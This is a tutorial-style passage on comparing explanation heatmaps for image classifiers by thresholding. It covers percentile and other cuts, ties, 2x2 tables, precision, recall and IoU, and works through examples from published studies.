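# Comparing Explanation Heatmaps by Thresholding: Precision, Recall and Relative Risk

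## Explanation maps and the question of whether two of them agree

An explanation map, or heatmap, is an array that scores each pixel of an image for its importance to some outcome, usually the output of an image classifier. If a network labels a photograph "bison", the map has high scores where the pixels counted towards that label. Researchers inspect the map by laying it over the image in colour, with warm colours for high scores. They also need a number to compare it with other maps of the same image. One way to get one is thresholding, which means keeping only the highest-scoring pixels of each map, discarding the scores and counting how many pixels the two sets share. Precision, recall and relative risk all turn that count into a measure of agreement.

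### Explanation maps and saliency maps

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, give a definition that covers most methods for classifiers. An attribution operator Φ takes a trained model f, an image x and a class c, and returns a map

S = Φ(f, x, c),

where S(u) is the contribution of location u to the evidence for class c. The score has a sign. A positive value marks evidence for the class and a negative value marks evidence against it.

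Occlusion is the easiest method to picture. The researcher covers a patch U of the image with some neutral value, runs the model again, and records how far the model's raw score z for the class has fallen:

S(U) = z(x) − z(x with U covered).

If covering the bison's head lowers the score from 8.0 to 5.5, the head gets 2.5. If covering a fence post raises the score from 8.0 to 8.4, the post gets −0.4. Other methods instead compute the gradient, which is how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One picture therefore has many explanation maps, depending on the model, the class, the method and the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), for example, has a separate map of one sports car for each of three questions: "why this class?", "why this class and not that one?" and "why this class and not that group of classes?"

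A gaze map is built from people's fixations, the points where their eyes come to rest. An eye tracker records these points, and researchers smooth them into a density, usually giving more weight to longer fixations. The map involves no classifier or class, and it has no negative values because its lowest possible value means that nobody looked there. To compare gaze maps with a model's explanation maps, Stefani and colleagues set the model's negative scores to zero, which discards all the evidence against the class.

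"Saliency map" here means a map of where people look, or of where a model predicts they will look. Lou, Lin and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *TranSalNet* and distinguish it from salient object detection, which cuts whole objects out of an image and returns a binary mask. But Stefani and colleagues, like much of the literature on explaining classifiers, also call the model's own explanation a saliency map, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends before interpreting an overlap figure.

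Eye tracking is expensive, and many studies use predicted gaze instead. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) examines six models that predict gaze. Each returns a single map per image, which can't show differences between viewers. Four of the six are deep networks trained on recordings of human attention. People tend to look near the middle of almost any picture, and these networks learned this centre bias, so they score the middle of the frame highly whatever the image shows.

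### Why people compare two maps

The comparison with human attention is probably the most familiar. Stefani and colleagues trained three families of network to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, then compared the networks' maps with gaze recordings for the same kinds of image. The gaze came from 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology, one radiologist, and 20 observers of faces. The networks were trained on labels alone, so any agreement with gaze emerged from learning the classification task. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), by contrast, training pushed a model's attention towards recorded gaze, and the share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell inside the human gaze region rose from 42% to 68%. This is good evidence that the training worked, but not that a model's attention would match human gaze without such training.

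People's gaze patterns also differ from each other, which limits how closely a map can be expected to match them. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compared the attention weights of four captioning models with the fixations of 49 people on 200 images. The average correlation between two people's fixation maps was only about 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other, so they used that correlation as a ceiling and expressed each model's result as a percentage of it. Models with a recurrent text decoder (an LSTM, an older design) reached 81–89% of the ceiling, and models with a Transformer decoder reached 47–74%. But the recurrent models' maps were also diffuse and changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, which shows that a map can match where people look on average without matching how sharply they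 focus or how they adapt to a task.

Two explanation methods applied to the same prediction often give different maps, which Krishna and colleagues (2024) named the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a test of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, though practitioners widely treat them as interchangeable. It adds that disagreement is informative only if both methods are meant to compute the same quantity, with the same model output and the same representation of a "missing" pixel. A gradient and an occlusion score are different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to always match.

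Even a single method can produce conflicting maps when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds floods in radar images by altering patches of those images. When they varied the size and shape of the patches and the replacement values, the resulting maps sometimes contradicted each other. They also repeat a warning from Krishna and colleagues that two maps can agree closely and both be wrong, which applies to every measure of overlap.

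Researchers can also hold the method fixed and change the model. Stefani and colleagues include this comparison because a gaze score can't show whether two networks that both match human gaze poorly also differ from each other or instead agree, presumably because they share a strategy that people do not use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites medical imaging work by Arun and colleagues (2021) in which maps reproduced poorly from one architecture to another.

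The remaining comparison is between a map and an expert's outline. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) scored heatmaps for chest X-rays against outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. An outline is already a set of pixels, so only the heatmap needs a threshold. They measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them.

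An explanation map can be correct even if it overlaps poorly with a radiologist's outline, as Wienholt and colleagues explain. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist naturally outlines the whole heart, while a classifier may need only the edge that shows how wide it is. Both are reasonable, but they overlap poorly. Wienholt and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture in some dataset carries the marker "R", every X-ray without one carries "L", and a network learns to read the marker. An explanation method that correctly shows what the network uses highlights the marker and scores zero against the outline of the fracture. A method that highlights bones at random sometimes hits the fracture and so scores higher. The correct explanation has low overlap because the network learned the wrong feature, which the explanation reveals.

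### The 2×2 table

After thresholding, each pixel is in both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither. Precision, recall and relative risk use only the counts of pixels in these four groups, which form a 2×2 table.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels. Map A keeps its 10 highest-scoring pixels, map B keeps its 20 highest, and 6 pixels are in both sets.

| | In B's set | Not in B's set | Total |
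|---|---|---|---|
| **In A's set** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Not in A's set** | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The kept share of a map is the fraction of all pixels that are in its set. It is 10/100 = 0.10 for A and 20/100 = 0.20 for B.

The measures also need a direction, because the fraction of A's pixels that are in B's set can differ from the fraction of B's pixels that are in A's set. The target is the map whose set we want to recover, and the predictor is the map we use to recover it. On this grid A is the predictor and B is the target, so the predictor's kept share is s = 0.10 and the target's is t = 0.20. These labels do not mean that A causes B or that B is the truth.

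Once the researcher has chosen the two kept shares, the table has only one number left to find. Call the shared fraction of all pixels h. The four cells, as fractions of the image, are then

- both sets: h
- predictor only: s − h
- target only: t − h
- neither: 1 − s − t + h

With h = 0.06, these give 0.06, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.76, which match the table above. The shared count could have been anything from 0, if the sets had no pixels in common, to 10, if B's set contained all 10 of the pixels A keeps. So the choice of threshold limits the possible overlap regardless of the image.

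The table loses information about which pixel had the top score and where each pixel lies. It would be the same whether A's 4 unshared pixels were right beside B's set or in the opposite corner.

### The running example

Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2025), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, studied which parts of an image matter when people judge how similar two things are. Their explanation maps are slightly unusual because they use a neural network to explain human judgements.

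The 720 images came from earlier work by Peterson and colleagues (2018) and fall into six categories of 120: animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture, means of transport, and a mixed category called "various". The human data are similarity judgements for pairs of images within a category. The network is VGG-16, a standard image classifier, in two versions, one trained on the ImageNet collection and the other on the Ecoset collection. Each image therefore gets two heatmaps, so the two models can also be compared with each other.

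VGG-16 passes an image through a stack of layers. The deepest convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where one learned pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. Later layers combine these maps into the image's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Two images count as similar for the model if their embeddings point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity.

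The heatmap for one image, the target image of the procedure, comes out as follows.

1. Take the model's similarities between this image and the other 119 in its category, and the 119 human judgements for the same pairs. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares only their rank orders. This is the baseline match, ρ.
2. Remove feature map k from this image only, leaving the other images alone. Recompute the embedding, the 119 similarities and the correlation. Call the result ρ(without k).
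3. The alignment importance score (AIS) of feature map k is the drop: AIS(k) = ρ − ρ(without k).
4. Repeat for all 512 feature maps.
5. Set every negative score to zero, divide the remaining scores by their sum so that they add up to 1, and use them as weights in an average of the image's 512 feature maps. That average is the heatmap.

In a hypothetical example, if removing a feature map lowers the correlation from 0.500 to 0.499, its score is 0.001. If removing it raises the correlation to 0.502, its score is −0.002. The feature was reducing the match with people, so the heatmap omits it.

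A preprint with the same title, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), describes the intact model's similarities as Spearman correlations and the reduced model's as cosines. The journal version uses cosines for both. The journal version is the better one to follow when reproducing the study, because with the preprint's measures the drop in step 3 would mix the effect of removing a feature with the effect of changing the formula.

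Two features of this procedure matter for any comparison. First, it scores feature maps rather than pixels, so a pixel is warm because an important pattern occurs there, and nobody has tested the effect of removing that pixel. Second, each image's heatmap uses all 119 of its judgements, including their noise, with none held out. Truong and colleagues did test separately whether high-scoring feature maps help predict judgements that were not used to choose them.

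The other map in the comparison comes from TranSalNet, a gaze-prediction network by Lou and colleagues that outputs a predicted density of human fixations for each image. They first trained it on 10,000 images from a dataset that uses mouse clicks as a stand-in for eye movements, and then on smaller sets with real eye tracking. Truong and colleagues did no eye tracking of their own, so their study compares the heatmaps only with predicted gaze.

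Truong and colleagues also compared AIS with Score-CAM, a method that weights feature maps by their usefulness for classification. Both methods score the same 512 feature maps, so the scores could be correlated directly, without thresholds. TranSalNet has its own architecture and shares no feature maps with VGG-16, so its saliency map can be compared with the AIS heatmap only pixel by pixel, and this comparison uses thresholding. The saliency map is the predictor and the AIS heatmap is the target. A chosen share of each map is kept, such as the top 5% of pixels. Pixels kept from the saliency map are called "salient" and those kept from the AIS heatmap "comparison-relevant", which gives the same 2×2 table as on the grid.

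Truong and colleagues make no explicit prediction about whether the two maps should agree. Some overlap would be natural, since both maps come from deep networks that respond to objects and their parts. The paper's example of a feature that ought to matter for comparing animals is the face, and faces also draw the eye. Still, Truong and colleagues write that there is "no requirement" for the maps to pick out the same things. TranSalNet computes a saliency map from a single image, whereas an AIS heatmap also depends on the other 119 images. For example, if one of the horse pictures in the transport category were moved to the animal category, people would presumably compare it on different grounds, so its AIS heatmap could change while its saliency map stayed the same.

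### The order of work

Before comparing two maps, the researcher makes sure they cover the same crop of the image on the same grid of pixels, and decides how to handle negative scores. The researcher then chooses a threshold for each map, which fixes the share of pixels kept. The two sets of kept pixels are used to fill in a 2×2 table for each image, compute the measures and average them over images. The researcher then calculates the values these measures would take by chance, for maps with no image-specific relation to each other. This is done before interpreting the scores, because a score means little until its chance level is known.

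## Choosing a threshold and turning each map into a set of pixels

Binarising a map means cutting it at a threshold. The resulting set of pixels depends on both the threshold and how the researcher prepared the map.

### One grid and one crop

Two maps of the same picture often have different sizes. Truong and colleagues shrank their 500×500 images to 224×224 pixels for VGG-16, whose deepest convolutional layer is then a grid of only 14×14 cells. Each cell must therefore stretch over 16×16 pixels for the heatmap to cover the resized image. They also gave VGG-16 and TranSalNet images with the same aspect ratio, which keeps the two maps comparable.

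It is better to enlarge the scores before thresholding them. The top 5% of 196 cells is 9.8 cells, so a threshold on the coarse grid has to keep nine or ten whole cells. Resizing the thresholded set also creates fractional values along its edge, which need a second threshold. The type of interpolation matters a little too. Bilinear interpolation stays within the range of the original scores, while cubic interpolation can overshoot it and add small negative scores to a map that had none.

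Cropping causes larger errors. Suppose one program shrinks the whole picture to 224×224, while another shrinks it to 256×256 and then keeps the central 224×224, as is common for image classifiers. A point at (200, 200) in the first map is at about (213, 213) in the second. Two 50×50 squares displaced by 13 pixels in both directions share only 37×37 pixels, or 55% of each. Running a black picture with one white square through both programs is a quick way to check whether the square lands in the same place.

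Padding should also be removed before computing a percentile, because it adds pixels that are not part of the picture. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made their brain scans square by cropping the width and adding rows of zeros to the height. If a photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 is padded to a square, a third of the square is padding, and the top 5% of the square contains as many pixels as 7.5% of the photograph.

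### Negative scores

Before thresholding a signed map, one can keep the signs, set negative scores to zero or take absolute values. Suppose three regions score 2.5, 1.0 and −3.0, and only one can be kept. Keeping the signs or setting negatives to zero selects the first region. Taking absolute values selects the third, even though it is evidence against the class. Absolute values are therefore useful for finding pixels that influenced the output at all, while the other two treatments are useful for finding pixels that supported it.

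Oliveira and colleagues took absolute values for every method they tested. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) did so for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the pixels by a rule from game theory. The same study includes GradCAM, which combines a layer's feature maps with weights from the gradient and then sets negative values to zero. Unlike a GradCAM set, a SHAP set in that comparison can therefore contain tissue that counted against a diagnosis of cancer, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

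The result also depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after the feature maps are combined. Truong and colleagues set negative weights to zero before averaging the feature maps. If one feature map contributes +2 to a pixel and another contributes −3, their procedure leaves the pixel at +2. Adding the contributions first would give −1, which would then be set to zero.

Negative scores also cause a problem when the researcher scales a map to 0–1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. If scores run from −4 to 6, a score of zero becomes 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 on the new scale corresponds to −1 on the old one, so the set includes pixels with negative scores, which are evidence against the class.

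### One cut per image or one for the dataset

Truong and colleagues computed percentiles separately for each image, so every image contributes the same number of pixels. The alternative is to put all images on one scale. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), which scores explanations against the outlines of triangles, does this by dividing every map by the largest value found anywhere in a test set of 1,000 examples.

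The two approaches can give very different sets. Suppose the highest score is 10 in one image and 1 in another. On a shared scale, the second image peaks at 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps none of its pixels. If each image has its own scale, both peak at 1 and both keep some pixels. A shared scale makes sense if a low score means the same thing in every image, because an empty set then means that nothing in the image mattered much. This condition doesn't hold for the alignment-importance heatmaps, because Truong and colleagues rescale each image's weights to add up to 1, which removes any difference between images in how much the features mattered overall.

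*Aligned explanations in neural networks* also includes a version that uses whichever cut maximises a detection score on the test set. That score is probably too high, because the same images are used to choose the cut and to compute the score. Choosing the cut on separate validation images avoids the problem.

### Six rules for the cut

An example map has ten pixels, with the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8, 10 and 16. The table gives the number of pixels that each rule keeps, first with these scores and then with their squares. Squaring doesn't change the pixels' ranking.

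| Rule | Kept | Kept after squaring | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile (here the 80th) | 2 | 2 | The important part is the same share of every image |
| As many pixels as the reference has (here 4) | 4 | 4 | A good map marks as much area as the reference |
| Fixed value after scaling to 0–1 (here 0.3) | 3 | 2 | The lowest and highest scores are meaningful anchors |
| Midpoint of minimum and maximum | 2 | 1 | The same, with the cut halfway between them |
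| One standard deviation above the mean | 2 | 1 | Important pixels stand out from a large unimportant majority |
| Otsu's method | 3 | 1 | The scores form two groups |

**Fixed value and midpoint.** On the original scores, a cut at 0.3 of the range is at 1 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.5. This cut depends heavily on the highest score. If the top pixel scored 100 instead of 16, the cut would rise to 30.7 and the set would shrink from three pixels to one. The midpoint rule uses 0.5 instead of 0.3. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) chose it in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* because heatmaps usually place the middle of the colour scale halfway between the lowest and highest scores.

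Zhao and colleagues expected the choice of threshold to affect the value of an overlap measure most, the ranking of images less, and a coarse grouping least. They used a coarse grouping to separate maps that overestimate the object, underestimate it or match it partly. They based it on the share of the object inside the set and the share of the set inside the object, counting values up to 0.25 as low, 0.35 to 0.65 as medium and 0.75 or more as high. The gaps between these ranges are a sensible precaution, because an image needs a fairly large change in one of the shares to move from one group to another. But they also used IoU at the same threshold as a continuous measure of how well a map matched its object, and the gaps don't make those values less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

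Their experiment also suggests what binarising discards. Ninety people picked the versions of explanation maps that captured the object in a photograph. A third saw binary masks, a third contour lines and a third heatmaps, always in nine versions with different settings. The number of versions people accepted rose with the map's IoU in all three groups, but the slope was 8.5 for contours and 8.0 for heatmaps, compared with 4.4 for masks. People apparently use the gradations to discount weakly highlighted regions, which a mask displays in the same way as strongly highlighted ones.

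Setting the threshold at **one standard deviation above the mean** lets the number of selected pixels vary with the distribution of scores, which is why *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) used it for gradient maps. It keeps about 16% of the pixels if the scores follow a bell curve. It fails when the important part fills most of the image. If 60% of pixels score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the threshold is 1.09 and no pixel reaches it.

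**Otsu's method.** Here the computer tries every possible cut. Each cut divides the pixels into a low group and a high group, and the computer calculates

w₀σ₀² + w₁σ₁²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the pixels and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the scores within them. The cut with the smallest total wins. For the ten original scores, putting 8, 10 and 16 in the high group gives 0.7 × 1.06 + 0.3 × 11.56 = 4.2. Moving the 8 to the low group gives 5.4, and leaving only the 16 in the high group gives 8.0, so the method keeps three pixels.

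Otsu's method works best when a histogram of the scores has two peaks. Many explanation maps have a single peak of low scores with a long tail, but the method still returns a threshold for them. It also returns a threshold for noise. If random scores are spread evenly over a range, the threshold falls near the middle and keeps about half the image.

*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025) compared Otsu's method with three other automatic rules. One cuts at the mean score. The triangle method draws a line from the histogram's peak to its far end and cuts where the histogram lies farthest below the line, which suits a histogram with a single peak. Li's method picks the cut that minimises a cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between the scores and their two-group summary. The mean usually kept more pixels than Otsu's method did. In one test on photographs, reported in an appendix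 to the preprint *REPEAT* (2024), the four rules had almost the same localisation score, between 0.704 and 0.708. Otsu's method did worse on robustness, scoring 0.363 against 0.211 to 0.216 for the others (lower is better). That test used one network and evaluated maps averaged over repeated cuts, so it is weak evidence about the overlap of two single sets of pixels.

One option is to keep as many heatmap pixels as the reference contains. Oliveira and colleagues added three to five artificial lesions to each brain scan, so they knew exactly which pixels separated the two classes. If the lesions covered n pixels, they kept the n highest-scoring pixels of the heatmap and computed the fraction that lay inside the lesions. This rule always allows a perfect score, but a fixed percentage may not, as Boggust and colleagues warn. For example, if the set covers 5% of the image and the reference covers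 25%, IoU can't exceed 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. Matching sizes only works when the reference is already a set of pixels. When two heatmaps are compared with each other, there is no such size to match, so someone still has to choose one.

### What a percentile cut keeps

Truong and colleagues set all their thresholds as percentiles. For one analysis, they cut the alignment-importance heatmap at the 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, which keeps the top 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its pixels. They compared each of these sets with the saliency map cut at every second percentile from 1 to 99. For relative risk, they kept the top 5%, 10% or 15% of pixels in both maps.

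Selecting the top 5% of pixels works for maps in different units because it depends only on how the pixels rank. Any strictly increasing function, such as squaring non-negative scores, taking the logarithm of positive ones or multiplying by a positive constant, preserves that ranking and so selects the same pixels. Predicted gaze and alignment importance can therefore be compared without converting one unit into the other.

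The drawback of keeping a fixed percentage of pixels is that the size of the set no longer depends on the map. The top 5% of a 224×224 map is about 2,509 of its 50,176 pixels, whether the scores have a sharp peak or differ only in the ninth decimal place, so even a map with no signal yields a full-sized set. If the important object fills 30% of the image, the top 5% can cover at most a sixth of it, and which sixth it covers depends on small differences in score. A flat map can't be detected from the set afterwards, but printing the minimum, maximum and a histogram of each map before thresholding will reveal it.

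### Ties and zeros

A percentile threshold keeps the intended share of pixels only if few pixels have exactly the threshold score. Suppose 70% of a map's pixels score zero, the rest score higher, and the researcher wants the top 40%. The 60th percentile is then zero, so a program that keeps pixels at or above the threshold keeps the whole image, while one that keeps only pixels above it keeps 30%.

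Keeping the whole image is the more dangerous outcome, because if the target's set contains every pixel, it contains every pixel the predictor keeps, and precision is 1 for any predictor. Both conventions are in use. Wickstrøm and colleagues count a pixel as important if its value is at or above the threshold, while Zhao and colleagues require the value to exceed it.

Ties at the top of the scale cause the opposite problem. If 8% of pixels share the maximum score, the 95th percentile equals the maximum. Selecting pixels above that threshold then keeps none, and selecting pixels at or above it keeps 8% instead of 5%.

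Blocks of equal scores have several common causes. GradCAM sets negative values to zero after adding up the feature maps, which can leave whole regions at zero. Methods that score segments of an image give every pixel in a segment the same value. Saving a map as an 8-bit image leaves at most 256 different scores for 50,176 pixels, and if the top score is stored as 255, scores below about 0.2% of the top score round to zero. This matters for gaze maps, which can be almost flat far from the predicted fixations. The alignment-importance heatmaps are less likely to contain such blocks, because they are weighted averages of non-negative feature maps, so a pixel is zero only if every feature map with a positive weight is zero there.

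The basic check is to record the share of pixels actually kept for every image and threshold. Without ties, it should match the intended share to within about one pixel. It also helps to count the distinct scores in each map and the pixels at its lowest and highest values.

The simplest remedy is to use only thresholds above the tied scores, which in the example means keeping 30% of the pixels or less. If the researcher needs 40%, they can rank the pixels and take an exact number, but a tenth of the image must then come from pixels that scored zero. Sorting routines often leave equal scores in storage order, so these extra pixels may all come from one edge of the picture. If both maps have zeros there, the two sets will share pixels for a reason unrelated to the image.

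Drawing the extra pixels at random, separately for each map, removes this false overlap. Alternatively, the researcher can give every zero pixel a fractional membership of 1/7, since the set needs another 10% of the image and the zero pixels cover 70%. If the two maps' draws are independent, multiplying the memberships pixel by pixel and summing the products gives the average number of shared pixels over all possible draws, with no need to draw any. With either method, a quarter of the set is unranked filler, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller set.

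Some researchers drop the affected images instead. Costa da Silva excluded any map in which fewer than 5% of pixels passed Otsu's cut. This rule removes more images for a method with sharply peaked maps than for one with broad maps, and the removed images probably had low overlap with a large outline. The study also excluded misclassified images, yet it reports the same total of 2,847 image patches for all methods and networks, so it is unclear how many maps each average includes. Studies that use such a rule should report the number excluded for each method.

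### When the threshold changes the ranking

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested how much the choice of threshold affects a comparison of methods. A network classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not, and seven explanation methods produced maps for 500 of them, 167 with melanoma and 333 without. Aksoy scaled each map to 0–1, cut it at 19 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and computed the IoU with an outline of the lesion at each threshold. The overall score was the area under the curve of IoU against threshold.

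Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME hides segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. XRAI scores whole regions. The averages over the 500 images were as follows.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
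| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| GradCAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

The ranking of methods depends on the threshold. XRAI leads at 0.3 and 0.5, and LIME leads narrowly at 0.7. LIME is only fourth at 0.3, and it rises because the other methods' scores fall while its own stays about the same. A researcher who tested only at 0.7 would therefore recommend LIME instead of XRAI.

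Aksoy's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that the choice of threshold can "alter rankings by over 200 percentage points". The figure comes from this formula:

relative difference = (area − IoU at the cut) / IoU at the cut.

For vanilla IG, the relative difference is −32.9% at 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. This measure compares a method's score at one cut only with that method's own area. The percentage is so large partly because the IoU at 0.7 is only 0.020. Despite the swing, vanilla IG ranks last at all three cuts and by area.

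LIME's relative difference is −10.0% at every cut because its IoU is constant and the area covers only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. A constant IoU of c gives an area of 0.9c, which is always 10% below c. For LIME, 0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409, exactly the area in the study. Aksoy reads the −10.0% as a sign that a single threshold is reliable for LIME, but the 10% only reflects the width of the threshold range. Dividing every area by 0.9 would turn it into an average IoU and remove the discrepancy without changing the order of the methods. XRAI's score would become 0.205.

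The average IoU is identical to four decimal places at three cuts, and the area fits the same value, which suggests that the LIME maps had only two values before Aksoy cut them. Some earlier setting had probably already selected the segments. Aksoy attributes the constant IoU to LIME's use of segments, but segments with graded scores would still drop out one by one as the cut rose, so IoU would change in steps. Costa da Silva's results also suggest that using segments isn't enough to keep IoU constant. Averaged LIME maps built from three ways of segmenting the image went from an IoU of 0.53 at a cut of 0.3 to 0.40 at 0.7.

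### Averaging over thresholds

Aksoy calls the area under the curve "threshold-free" and recommends it as standard practice. Its advantage over a single threshold is that researchers can't try several and publish the most flattering one. But they still have to choose a range of thresholds and a scale on which to space them evenly, and these choices affect the result.

Suppose we square every score in a map that runs from 0 to 1. The pixels keep their ranks, and a threshold of τ on the new scores selects the same pixels as a threshold of √τ on the old ones. For example, 0.25 on the new scores corresponds to 0.5 on the old ones. Averaging IoU evenly over the new thresholds therefore weights each old threshold u in proportion to u, so 0.9 counts nine times as much as 0.1. If a method's IoU falls as the threshold rises, squaring the scores reduces the area under its curve of IoU against threshold.

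The area is low for maps with a few very high scores. The highest score sets the top of the scale, so most other pixels fall below most of the 19 cuts, and the sets are tiny. A tiny set has a low IoU with a large outline even if all its pixels are inside. Vanilla IG's low area may therefore reflect the shape of its score distribution as well as poor localisation.

Averaging over the share of pixels kept instead, for example from the top 1% to the top 30%, solves the scaling problem because changing the map's values without changing their order leaves the same pixels in each set. The range still matters, because an even average from 1% to 99% gives half its weight to sets that cover more than half the image, and few people would call those a selection of important pixels.

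An average over thresholds can also hide which method is better at each one. In Aksoy's data, SmoothGrad IG beats GradCAM at 0.3 but loses to it at 0.5 and 0.7. The areas under their curves are almost equal, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.156). Publishing the whole curve, over a range of thresholds chosen before seeing the results, shows where each method does better.

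Results varied less with the threshold in Costa da Silva's sensitivity check, which compared Otsu's threshold with fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 for one of the study's three networks. The check used image patches of lymph-node tissue with pathologists' outlines of the cancer.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU with Otsu's cut | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
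| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GradCAM | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

All five methods keep their places, and Costa da Silva concludes that the evaluation is robust to the choice of threshold. That seems fair for these maps and this range of thresholds. The scores fall by similar amounts, between 0.11 and 0.13, so one method is unlikely to overtake another. In Aksoy's comparison, the falls ranged from zero to 0.14, and the leading method changed. Whether a ranking holds probably depends on how similarly the methods' scores are distributed, and a researcher can check that it holds only by repeating the comparison at several thresholds. Three are enough for a first check. Even when the ranking is stable, the values can change. GradCAM++ scores 0.56 or 0.44 depending on the threshold, so IoUs from studies that used different thresholding rules shouldn't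 be compared directly.

### Pixels close to the cut

Some explanation methods use random numbers, so they give a slightly different map on each run. A pixel with a score near the threshold may be in the set on one run and out of it on the next. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that the spread of a pixel's score is a poor guide to whether this will happen. In their example, the threshold is 2, and two pixels score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. The second score is far less precise, but both pixels are safely above the threshold.

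The REPEAT method makes ten maps of the same image, applies a threshold to each one, and records whether each pixel passed. If p is the probability that a pixel passes, the pixel's uncertainty is p(1 − p). A pixel that passes nine times out of ten has an uncertainty of 0.09, one that passes five times has the maximum of 0.25, and one that always passes has zero.

Before averaging, the published formula multiplies each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map. A pixel with half the top score in every map therefore gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, even if it passes all ten times. This hardly matters in the example that Wickstrøm and colleagues plot, where all the scores lie between about 0.79 and 0.81, but it would matter for a map whose scores fall towards zero. A plain count of passes is safer for judging an overlap.

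Neither map in Truong and colleagues' study involves random draws once the networks are trained, so repeating the run would give the same sets of pixels. But the heatmap does depend on human judgements. Recomputing it from resampled judgements, with the same percentile cutoff each time, would show which of its top pixels depend on a few people's answers.

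## Computing precision and recall and reading the curve

Once both maps are sets of pixels, the researcher can divide their overlap by the size of either set. Precision is the fraction of the predictor's set that is also in the target's set, and recall is the fraction of the target's set that is also in the predictor's set. If the two sets share a fraction h of the image's pixels, and the kept shares are s for the predictor and t for the target, then

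precision = h/s

recall = h/t.

On the 100-pixel grid, map A keeps 10 pixels, map B keeps 20, and they share 6. With A as the predictor, precision is 6/10 = 0.6 and recall is 6/20 = 0.3. Using B as the predictor swaps the two values. The overlap is the same either way, so readers need to know which map was the predictor to interpret a precision of 0.6.

IoU has the same value in both directions, and it follows from the other two measures:

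1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

For the grid, 1/0.6 + 1/0.3 − 1 = 4, so IoU is 0.25. If the two sets are the same size, precision and recall both equal the overlap fraction, q, and the direction doesn't matter.

Precision and recall come from tests of classifiers, where the target is a known label and anything selected outside it is an error. Neither of two heatmaps is such a label, so one has to be chosen as the target. Truong and colleagues chose the alignment-importance heatmap because they wanted to find out how well a pixel's salience predicts its inclusion in that heatmap, but they could equally have asked the reverse. Low precision in their study means that much of the predicted gaze falls outside the comparison-relevant area, not that the gaze prediction is wrong.

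### From one pair of values to a curve

A single pair of values depends on both thresholds. A precision-recall curve holds one threshold still and varies the other:

1. Fix the target's threshold, so that t stays the same throughout.
2. Set the predictor's threshold very high, so that it keeps only a few pixels, and compute precision and recall.
3. Lower the predictor's threshold and compute them again, until the predictor keeps almost the whole image.
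4. Plot each pair as a point, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis.

Suppose B keeps its top 20 pixels on the grid, and A keeps more and more of its own.

| Pixels A keeps | Shared with B | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 70 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

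Recall never falls as A's set grows, because the set keeps every pixel it already shares with B's. Precision rises if the fraction of new pixels in B's set is higher than the fraction of old ones, and falls if it is lower. Going from 5 to 10 pixels adds five, of which two are in B's set. That fraction, 0.4, is below the earlier precision of 0.8, so precision drops to 0.6. If all five had been in B's set, precision would have risen to 0.9.

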